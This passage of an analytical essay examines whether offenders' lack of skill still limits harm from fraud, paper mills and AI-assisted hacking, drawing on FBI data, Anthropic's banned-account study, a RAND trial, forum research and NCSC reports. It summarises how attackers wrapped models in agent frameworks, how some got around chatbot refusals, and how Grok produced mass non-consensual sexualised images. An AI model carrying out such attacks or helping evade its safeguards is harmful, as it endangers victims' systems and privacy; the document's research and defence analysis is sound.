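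Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, involved cryptocurrency. In a typical case, a scammer contacts the victim by text message or through a dating app, moves the conversation to a private channel, and introduces a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, so the victim sends more money. When the victim tries to withdraw it, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears. Of the 3,780 victims the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed.

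The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, which use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for about a third of reported losses, so organised groups probably account for a larger share of losses from internet crime than of unpaid UK tax. The people typing the messages need not be experts, because the enterprise supplies the scripts, the fake platform and the means of collecting the money. Their skill is therefore a poor guide to the enterprise's capability, just as customers' skill is a poor guide to a paper mill's.

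The complaints record victims rather than offenders, so they can't show directly how many people are responsible, but individual cases give some idea. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a call-centre network in Noida, near Delhi, and arrested six people. The network had posed as technical support staff and US government agencies, and the FBI linked it to more than 600 American victims and $48.7 million in losses. That equals the losses from about 43,000 average phishing complaints. Sixty networks of the same size would account for everything that Americans and others reported losing to these two kinds of fraud in 2025. The real number of networks is unknown, and police are more likely to pursue a large network than a small one.

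Ten variants of ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, accounted for 56.8% of the ransomware incidents reported to the FBI. More than one offender can use the same variant, because developers often rent their software to other criminals, but those criminals depend on the few people who write it.

### AI in the complaints

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of them but 71% of their losses, or $632 million. The average loss in an AI-related investment complaint was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for investment fraud in general.

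The FBI's AI label doesn't establish that AI made those scams more profitable, because the FBI applies it to any complaint that refers to AI. The label may therefore include ordinary frauds, such as selling shares in an imaginary AI company. It also leaves out victims who never realised that a model had written the messages or faked the video, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. There is no trend to examine yet, because this was the first of the FBI's annual reports with a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*.

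### What people don't report

Most victims probably don't file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America puts actual losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier throughout, in which case its estimates can't show whether people report some crimes more often than others.

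Reporting rates surely vary with the size of the loss. Someone who loses a pension has much more reason to write to the FBI than someone who loses $50 to a fake shop, though shame may prevent it. Small losses are therefore probably more undercounted. But even if victims had reported every dollar of investment fraud, actual phishing losses would have to be 40 times the reported figure to match it. The ranking of these crimes is much more reliable than HMRC's ranking of behaviours, which depends on auditors judging people's intentions correctly.

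Money is also a poor measure of some of the harm. The FBI received 11,316 submissions from people under 20 about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures of the victim. The reported losses came to $1.3 million, or about $115 per submission. The reported ransomware losses of $32 million are too low because they normally exclude lost business and the cost of repairing systems, and because some organisations report no loss at all.

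### Few offenders need not mean skilled ones

Police records can link offences to individual people, which complaints usually can't do. *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), by the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin, traced 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from age ten to eighteen. About a third of them acquired a police record. The study classed the 627 boys with at least five offences each as chronic offenders. These boys were 6% of the whole group and committed just over half of its 10,214 recorded offences. They averaged more than eight offences each, while the other boys with a record averaged fewer than two.

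The chronic offenders were 18% of the boys with a record, but as with the Swedish study of violent convictions, the percentage depends on whether people without a record are counted. Some of the concentration also comes from how the researchers chose the group, as with the flagged editors at *PLOS ONE*. Police who already know a boy may also suspect him first when something goes missing, which would add to his record even if he offended no more than his neighbours.

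The boys committed many offences, but that isn't evidence that they were skilled. Among the Swedes, persistent violent offending was associated with personality disorders, drug problems and a first violent conviction before the age of 19. People with long criminal records are presumably not the best at avoiding detection. Harm was concentrated in both studies because a few people offended repeatedly, which in the harm identity means more attempts per offender rather than a higher chance of success.

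Tax and fraud only partly support the general law sometimes drawn from the Philadelphia result, that a small group causes most of the trouble in any field. More than half of small companies may be filing incorrect tax returns. In investment fraud, a small group may well take most of the money, but for reasons that have little to do with why some teenage boys were often in trouble.

### Why some losses spread and others concentrate

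One reason is that a capable offender can take more than a careless one. A careless company can't underpay by more than its tax bill, which may be small. A gang that invents a business and claims VAT refunds on purchases it never made has no such limit, because its claims don't depend on real income. An investment scammer can take everything a victim owns or can borrow. In 2025, the FBI received complaints from 18,589 people who had each lost more than $100,000 to crimes involving cryptocurrency.

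Losses also concentrate where an offender can repeat the act quickly and at little expense. A careless trader usually makes the same mistake once a year, on one tax return, while a scam call centre can use its script on another victim within minutes and loses almost nothing when a call fails.

Organisations have an advantage in frauds where earning the victim's trust takes work. A cryptocurrency scam may need weeks of conversation and a convincing website. A group can divide that work among its staff and reuse the website for thousands of victims, while a lone beginner has to do all of it to defraud the first one. Filing a false tax return doesn't require a relationship with anyone. HMRC processes millions of returns and can't question each one, so careless and dishonest filers both benefit from the chance that their returns won't be questioned.

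Some crimes also depend on a service that is hard to find. A fraudster who persuades a company to wire $1 million needs a bank account that can receive it without raising an alarm. In March 2025 a Missouri resident sent more than $1.3 million, meant for a house purchase, to a fraudulent account. In April an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account, whose owner was the victim of a separate scam. Because the FBI had already alerted the bank, the bank questioned the second payment and the city was able to recall it. One case can't show how scarce such accounts are, but criminals with plenty of them would probably not have reused this one, and their reliance on it gave investigators a chance to intervene.

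Scientific publishing meets some but not all of these conditions. It allows repetition, as Fujii and the paper mills both showed. Mills also depend on a scarce service, the cooperation of editors and conference organisers, which is probably the main reason their papers cluster in particular journals. Careless authors don't need that cooperation, so their fabricated references turn up nearly everywhere.

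The condition about trust hardly applies to paper mills. Reviewers already trust strangers, so a mill gains little from being better than a careless author at winning their confidence. Its advantage over a careless author is much smaller than a scam compound's advantage over a lone beginner.

The damage one offender can do is harder to measure in publishing, because nobody loses a fixed sum when a bad paper appears. It depends on how many people rely on the paper, and as PREDIMED showed, even the damage from an honest mistake has no fixed upper limit. On the whole, publishing resembles tax in how easily careless work gets through, and organised fraud in how much paper mills depend on a few contacts.

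The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Holding such conversations is much of the work that criminal enterprises now force trafficking victims to do. A lone scammer with a good model may eventually be able to do this work too, but would still need a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet to receive the money.

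## Who misuses AI models, and does lack of skill still limit the harm?

Some misuse requires only the AI product, whereas a lone scammer also needs somewhere to receive the money. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced a feature that used the chatbot Grok to alter real photographs. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes it as one-click editing. People used it to undress strangers and celebrities in photos, and the resulting images appeared on X.

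The *New York Times* found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images of adults and children in 11 days. It took a sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, classified them with the help of AI, and scaled up the result:

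**estimated total = 12,995 sexualised ÷ 20,000 sampled × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million**

The two totals are closer than they look, because CCDH's figure covers two more days than the other and, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, includes almost two million images of women.

With a random sample of that size, chance would throw the total off by only about 1%. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total much more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that CCDH counted any image showing a sexual position, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. The group did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million may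 therefore be pictures that people made of themselves, and the number of victims is unknown.

CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children. It extrapolated this from about 100 such images in its sample, so sampling error could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. Even the lower end would be nearly 19,000 images in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images that appeared to show children were still accessible on X on 15 January.

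None of these counts shows how many people were responsible. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* quotes a Peryton Intelligence analysis that found requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January. CCDH's estimate averages about 273,000 sexualised images a day, so either Peryton counted more narrowly or many requests produced several images. A small group of heavy users could have made most of the images, or hundreds of thousands of people could have made a few each.

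A user who wanted to humiliate a colleague was a low-skill offender, while one who meant it as a joke and never considered the colleague's consent was closer to a careless one. Neither needed photo-editing skills, so lack of skill no longer limited the harm. The harm depended instead on whether X offered the feature, which it restricted to paying users on 9 January and restricted further on 14 January.

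### The 832 banned accounts

Breaking into a computer network has traditionally taken much more expertise than editing a photograph. The largest published record of people who tried it with AI comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

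Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. Anthropic banned more than 832 that year, but the team kept only those with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The sample therefore omits people who gave up before leaving much of a record and people skilled enough to avoid notice.

The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the user's characteristics, including apparent intent and technical skill; how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted; and the actual or possible impact. Most formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, as the harm identity does, because an attack with no chance of success does no damage. An account that scored 30, 30 and 0 on the three parts would get 60 under addition but zero under multiplication.

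Guru and colleagues chose addition over multiplication because they wanted to know which accounts deserved attention. One example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces something dangerous while experimenting with a coding tool. Multiplication would hide this case because the user has no harmful intent. Another example is an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. The team acknowledges that, as a result, the score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also can't measure how much damage the 832 accounts did.

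The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The team thinks better detection may have contributed. The number of riskier accounts for every ten low-risk ones rose from about five to about 13. If the attackers had not changed, Anthropic must have become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, but perhaps a possible one for investigators who were still learning what to look for.

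People also asked for help preparing an attack somewhat less often, and for help after a break-in more often. Guru and colleagues saw more specialists in the second half, but also more people of low and moderate skill using Claude during live attacks. The range of methods hardly changed, with a median of 16 per account in both halves.

### How little skill predicted

If skill still limited what attackers could do with AI, the more skilled accounts should generally have been more worrying, but they were only slightly so. The team removed technical skill from the score, so that it would not be compared with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared).

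Removing skill from the score left the accounts in nearly the same order, with the same six at the top. The least skilled users averaged about 16 methods and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*. The highest-scoring accounts stood out because their users used the model for hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into.

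The true link between skill and harm may be stronger than the correlation of 0.28 suggests. Everybody in the sample had done enough to be worth documenting, and leaving out the failures weakens the correlation, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if you look only at professionals. Investigators also had to judge skill partly from activity in which the model did much of the work. Finally, the harm score rises with the model's contribution, which is probably greatest for people who can do least on their own. A beginner who relied on Claude at every step could therefore score higher than an expert who asked it for one small thing and did far more damage.

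The study shows that a company can't safely ignore an account just because its owner seems inept, though not that inept users are as dangerous as experts.

### A capable group, and what others copied from it

One attacker in the study scored the maximum of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes that attacker's campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

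The group used 30 methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and choose each next step itself. The model performed up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the training company AI CERTs, which adds that some researchers urge caution because little of this has been independently validated. Anthropic developed the model, detected the misuse and identified the culprit, so outsiders have to take much of the account on trust.

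The group's skill was in building that system. AI mainly saved it labour, which raises the number of attempts per offender in the harm identity. A state agency that already had competent hackers could now have each of them pursue more targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the group built for itself. The company concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how advanced it looks.

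The cases include an espionage operator aligned with Russia who targeted more than 20 organisations, affiliates of a criminal collective, and a lone political activist who used stolen access to AI models. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes another case, in which two undergraduates in China ran an automated search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

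A person working alone may still be skilled. Undergraduates who can keep a team of AI agents searching for new flaws around the clock may be very good at it. Anthropic says AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling", and the cases fit that description better than the idea of complete beginners running spy campaigns. It seems clearer that AI has replaced the attackers' colleagues than that it has replaced their expertise.

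Anthropic also warns that these cases are the most notable it has found, not typical ones. They can show that one or two people now do what once took a team, but not how often that happens. None of the cyber operations involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models.

### Beginners with and without a model

A randomised trial can show what people would have achieved without AI, which records of misuse can't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned one from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports the results.

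Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges in a trial about attackers below expert level. They included novices and people with a technical background, and only half had access to AI. The challenges formed three complete attacks of varying difficulty and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

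| Difference that AI made | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest attack | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Nearly everyone failed at the harder attacks, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

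AI may still have made a difference. If the participants were evenly divided between the two skill levels, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With groups that small and about half the participants succeeding, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so the trial could miss an effect that would matter a great deal outside the laboratory. If AI really does let an extra 18 in every 100 beginners complete a simple attack, and thousands of beginners try, they would complete hundreds more attacks.

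The speed comparison is also hard to interpret because it includes only people who finished. AI may have helped some slow participants, who would otherwise have dropped out, to finish. This would make the average gain in speed look smaller than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because it gave people the basic knowledge or the motivation to continue. AI helped less with the later steps, where most attempts presumably ended. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of these participants needed at least three more tries. Refusals therefore slowed about a fifth of the AI users appreciably, although determined attackers would be more patient than people in a study.

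The models in the trial are now old. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that the security company XBOW found that GPT-5 missed 40% of the software flaws in its tests, while the later GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code than its predecessor did with it, which matters because most outside attackers don't have the code. Cheaper models tended to get lost in moderately complex tasks in early 2026, but by August they could complete most of them.

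XBOW tested models rather than people, so its results can't be converted into a new figure for novices. But they bear on the trial's main finding, that novices started well and then got stuck. If a model can continue by itself, its user doesn't need to understand the later steps.

CrowdStrike, another security company, has described a case that looks similar. The attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. The model found one in ninety minutes. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, stressed how rudimentary the instructions were (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Writing them required no expertise, though the attacker may have been an expert who saw no need to type more.

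### What criminals tell one another

Criminals were not very impressed by AI, judging by what they wrote to each other. Researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, for discussions of AI from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They used machine learning and also read samples by hand. The main result, which the University of Edinburgh announced in May 2026, was that AI coding assistants had mostly helped people who were already skilled. The tools still took considerable knowledge to use well and had not made it much easier to get into cybercrime.

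The forum members had more success using AI to run social media bots, some for fraud and some for harassing women, and to disguise patterns that defenders look for. The researchers also found that the main chatbots' refusals were having a significant effect, though there were early signs that some members could get around them.

AI had changed so little partly because beginners already had help. Before ChatGPT, most cybercrime was already an industry in which people with few skills rented or bought ready-made tools, so AI helped them less than it would help someone starting with nothing. Much the same is true of paper mill customers, who gain little from a chatbot because they can buy a finished paper for a few hundred dollars.

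Ben Collier, one of the Edinburgh researchers, advised industry not to panic yet. He was more worried about companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. If he is right, companies that fail to secure their AI systems may help low-skill offenders more than chatbots do.

### Can both findings be right?

The forum study suggests that skill still matters a lot, and Anthropic's data that it matters rather little. These two studies and the RAND trial covered different people and measured different things.

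| | Guru and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | University of Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 832 banned accounts | 157 trial participants | Members of criminal forums |
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | September 2025 to January 2026 | From November 2022 |
| Tools | Claude, mostly its coding agent | Several leading models of 2025 | Whatever members discussed |
| Measure | How concerning the activity was | Completion of set attacks | What members wrote about AI |
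| Result on skill | Weak link with risk | Novices may gain more | Mostly the skilled benefited |

The forums probably understate how useful AI is to beginners, and the banned accounts probably overstate it. Someone who tried a chatbot, got no useful help and complained about it on a forum would be part of the Edinburgh evidence, but would probably not have left Anthropic enough detail to be among the 832. A criminal who was using AI successfully might be in Anthropic's sample but have good reason not to discuss it on a forum.

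The dates also matter. The forum discussions begin with the first version of ChatGPT, which could write a short program but could not run it, read the error and try again. Four in five of Anthropic's accounts used Claude Code, an agent that can do all three. If better models explain the disagreement, forum posts from late 2026 should show many more beginners reporting success.

Part of the disagreement may also arise because the studies asked different questions. The forum researchers asked who benefited from AI, while Guru and colleagues measured whether skilled accounts were more concerning and found that they were, slightly. Skilled people could gain more from AI while beginners also become dangerous enough to worry about. Both groups would then score higher on concern, with little difference between them.

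The forum result probably describes most criminals up to 2025 better, because it covers people who failed as well as people who succeeded. It is a poor guide to the end of 2026, when attackers could combine stronger models with free software that supplied much of the expertise they lacked.

### Familiar attacks, more of them

In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The consequences ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems. The attackers used automated frameworks that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers.

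*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and relied on tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agency still said the frameworks increased attackers' capability, because they worked faster than a person, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run.

In the harm identity, that mostly increases the number of attempts. If one organisation in 50 has left a known weakness open, an attacker who checks ten organisations a week by hand would find a way into one about every five weeks. With an agent that checks 500 a week, the same attacker would find a way into about ten every week without being any more skilled. Saving time can also add offenders, because people who would not have spent weeks learning to do it by hand may be willing to spend an evening setting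 up an agent.

Agencies elsewhere also described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. The US cybersecurity agency issued a guide to defending against such attacks on 1 December, and Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, notes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

The evidence for a rise is recent and depends on what organisations report. On 3 November, British officials were still saying that experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described a rise that had begun in September. Delays in reporting incidents may explain the change. The two statements may also concern different things, since the autumn attacks used old flaws that organisations had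 failed to fix, not newly discovered ones.

The NCSC's account doesn't establish who was responsible. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework, and CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has said the danger lies in the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", The Record reports. Nobody has published a breakdown of the autumn attacks by attackers' skill level.

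The attacks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. One would expect both from people who rely on a tool they don't fully control, whereas a skilled intruder normally tries to be quiet. But an expert who can attack 500 organisations at once may not mind if most of them notice, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

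For now, attackers' lack of skill probably still protects organisations that fix known weaknesses promptly, and protects other organisations much less, but this may change. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test network is easier to attack than a real one that people are monitoring, but a beginner with access to either model would depend much less on finding a victim who had neglected basic security.

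## Which safeguards stop careless users, and which stop capable ones?

A beginner can attack a network with a strong AI model only if the developer grants access and the model doesn't refuse. Developers and publishers can stop some misuse early by checking everything automatically or controlling who gets access. They can also punish offenders afterwards or act against a service that many offenders share. Automatic checks work best against careless people, and action against shared services works best against organised ones.

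### Automatic checks and refusals

Journals can check references at submission with software that looks up every cited work and reports any it can't find. Topaz's team wants journals to do this before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The check suits careless authors because most of them don't want to cite a nonexistent article and can remove it once the journal points it out. It would not catch a paper mill's manuscript that has invented results but real references.

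The check can also be part of the tool that finds the references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus and Elicit, and concluded that they almost never invent sources. The tools retrieve real papers, and ordinary code, not the language model, verifies each citation. A test of 100 references can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, although Tay found the same result in earlier studies. The tools still sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and looking up the title won't reveal that.

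AI developers can make their models refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block some requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk, Guru and colleagues report. Refusals probably work best on people who are not very determined. They slowed some participants in the RAND trial and frustrated members of criminal forums, the Edinburgh researchers found. If Grok had refused by default to undress people in photographs, that would have stopped the careless users and most of those who meant harm.

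Many cybersecurity requests are harder to judge, because a company testing its own network may ask for exactly what an intruder would. Treating all such requests the same way would either leave defenders without help or help attackers.

### A thousand interceptions a month

Publishers now screen for much more than bad references. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) uses the views of 18 specialists at 13 organisations to describe publishers' methods. STM is a trade association of scientific publishers, and nearly all the specialists worked for publishers, so the study is closer to the industry's account of its own work than to an independent test.

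When a manuscript arrives, software checks details such as email addresses, images and references, and looks for signs of coordination with other submissions. Staff then assess the suspicious manuscripts. Some publishers check again after the editor accepts a paper but before the author is told, to confirm that the peer review was substantive. This gives the publisher a chance to overrule an editor who is cooperating with a paper mill.

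One publisher in the study had a surge of papers based on public datasets, and many of the papers were poor. It wrote rules on how authors must validate such results and began rejecting non-compliant papers before peer review. The publisher did not have to decide whether a formulaic paper came from a paper mill or a careless researcher, which is hard for outsiders to tell.

A paper mill that spreads its manuscripts over many journals may look harmless to each of them. In 2022 STM launched the Integrity Hub, which lets publishers share screening tools and look for patterns across publishers. In January 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* reported that more than 35 publishers were using the Hub to screen about 125,000 papers a month, and that it was detecting about 1,000 suspect ones.

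A thousand a month is 12,000 a year, slightly more than all the papers Wiley has retracted since the Hindawi investigation. Stopping a bad paper before publication is also better than retracting it later, when other researchers may already have relied on it. But the figure can't show how well the screening works, because nobody knows how many mill papers got through:

**share caught = mill papers intercepted ÷ (mill papers intercepted + mill papers missed)**

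If paper mills wrote 1% of the 125,000 papers, they wrote 1,250, and the Hub caught at most 80% of those. If they wrote 3%, the earlier estimate for published biology and medicine, it caught at most 27%. If they wrote 10%, it caught at most 8%.

Even these shares assume every interception was correct, but STM calls the papers only "suspected". A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine manuscripts would produce more than 1,200 false alarms a month, which is one reason publishers have people review the flags. The total may also count a manuscript more than once if someone submitted it to several publishers.

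The Hub has since grown, but its reported catch has not.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | More than 35 | More than 50 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Suspected mill papers intercepted each month | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Based on these figures from STM (2025) and STM (2026), the intercepted share fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Paper mills may have started avoiding these publishers or become better at passing the checks, or the publishers that joined may never have attracted many mill papers. STM may also not have done a new count, since the data behind the June figures are still dated September 2025.

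A paper mill whose customers only need a publication that counts can also submit an intercepted paper to a publisher outside the Hub. The Hub's members are a small part of the thousands of publishers worldwide.

### Controlling who gets in

More than 7,000 journals now collect authors' ORCID identifiers, which distinguish researchers who share a name, and some publishers also ask for an institutional email address. These identity checks make it harder to submit a paper or a review as somebody who doesn't exist, as Tanu.pro apparently did with its fake reviewers. They do little to stop a paper mill's customers, who are often real academics with real university addresses. They also wouldn't have caught the invented reference in Topaz's manuscript, because he would have passed any identity check.

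arXiv has tried several controls on access. Since January 2026, new authors have needed a publication record or a recommendation from an established user, together with an institutional email address, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which summarised a report in *Nature*. This might reduce the number of fabricated references, because Yin's team found more of them in papers whose senior authors had published little. It also keeps out beginners and independent researchers who have done nothing wrong.

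arXiv stopped accepting computer science review papers that had not already been published elsewhere, on the grounds that many contained generated text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested that reasoning with two detection methods. Generated text was more common in reviews, but arXiv receives so many more papers of other kinds that these included an estimated total of almost six times as many generated papers. The rule could also halve the number of papers in the Computers and Society subfield. Generated text isn't necessarily careless, so the study can't show how many bad papers the rule stops. It does show that a rule aimed at the category with the highest rate of generated text can miss most generated papers.

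On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September and generated almost 9,000 support requests. About 300 volunteers moderate the site.

Submissions totalled 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily average rose only from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month is too short to judge the limit, and the total might have been higher without it. A limit of two papers would cut the total sharply only if a few people submitted much of it. If most of the growth comes from people who each submit one or two papers, the limit will barely affect them.

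Researchers disagree about whether the limit is too strict. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature* that it won't hold back research, since two papers a month is already a lot of work. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland thinks it is too easy to get around. The limit has also slowed some good papers. In October, nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to appear.

AI developers can use identity checks for requests that both attackers and defenders make. Anthropic sends the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program so that people who work in defence can still get help from its models. A careless or low-skill user who is just curious is unlikely to apply. A capable group is better able to present convincing credentials, so verification is a weaker barrier to the people who could do the most harm with access.

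In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a limited group first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model can do in an attack before the public can use it. The delay affects both beginners and experts, but it helps only if defenders use the time to fix their systems. It also ends when another developer releases a comparable model without the same restrictions. The attackers in autumn 2026 were using cheap open models and illegally resold access, which one company's verification scheme can't control.

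### Punishing the people who get caught

In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalty for unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that authors would be banned for a year and would then have to get papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them, 404 Media reports. The penalty requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as a nonexistent reference or a leftover note from a chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors may still use language models to draft, edit or analyse, as The Next Web points out, but they must check the result.

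arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer review first only in some cases, typically for three papers. All the co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration rather than suspend everyone.

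Even a small risk of a year's ban should make checking references worthwhile. If arXiv caught only one affected paper in 20, authors who posted one would be banned for an average of 2.6 weeks (52 ÷ 20), whereas checking the references takes an hour or two. But the threat deters only authors who know about the rule and realise they might be breaking it.

The arXiv ban is much less of a threat to a paper mill. The mill's customers are suspended because their names are on the paper, while the mill keeps their money and looks for other customers. Buyers might become more cautious if many of them lost access, but most are paying for a journal article that their employer will count, not for a posting on arXiv, which is free.

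Enforcement is the main difficulty. Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Yin's team estimated that 3,353 fabricated references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. Even at five per paper, that would be about 670 papers that month, each needing evidence strong enough to justify a suspension. arXiv has a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers, but the language-model moderation tools it is testing are far from ready, Dietterich told *Nature*.

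Journals have the same trouble with retractions. STM's study found that a clear case of plagiarism might take weeks to resolve, while one with many authors or disputed facts can take years. Investigating papers in batches saves work, since evidence about one corrupt editor or one set of copied images may apply to dozens of papers. It is also more likely to expose a capable offender, because the pattern may not be visible in any single paper. Careless authors aren't connected in this way, so a journal has to deal with them one at a time.

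The number of accounts an AI company bans is about as hard to interpret as the Hub's thousand interceptions, because it doesn't show how many of the banned users came back under another name or switched to another model. A ban probably stops some people who were only experimenting, but a group that needs AI for its business has a strong reason to find another way to get it.

Investigations may be more valuable for what they teach the investigators. Guru and colleagues found that the clearest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The difference is not large, but lateral movement is a better guide to risk than the user's apparent skill. Anthropic has since expanded its automatic detection to look for such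 behaviour. One publisher in STM's study similarly passes its investigators' findings to the team that builds its screening software.

### Cutting off a shared supplier

The best evidence on shared services comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam advertisements for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software through to the sale. They collected nearly a billion links over three months in 2010, visited the websites, and grouped the sites by the business behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders to see who supplied the goods and which banks received the money.

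Payment details for 76 purchases led to only 13 banks. Three of them handled payment for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

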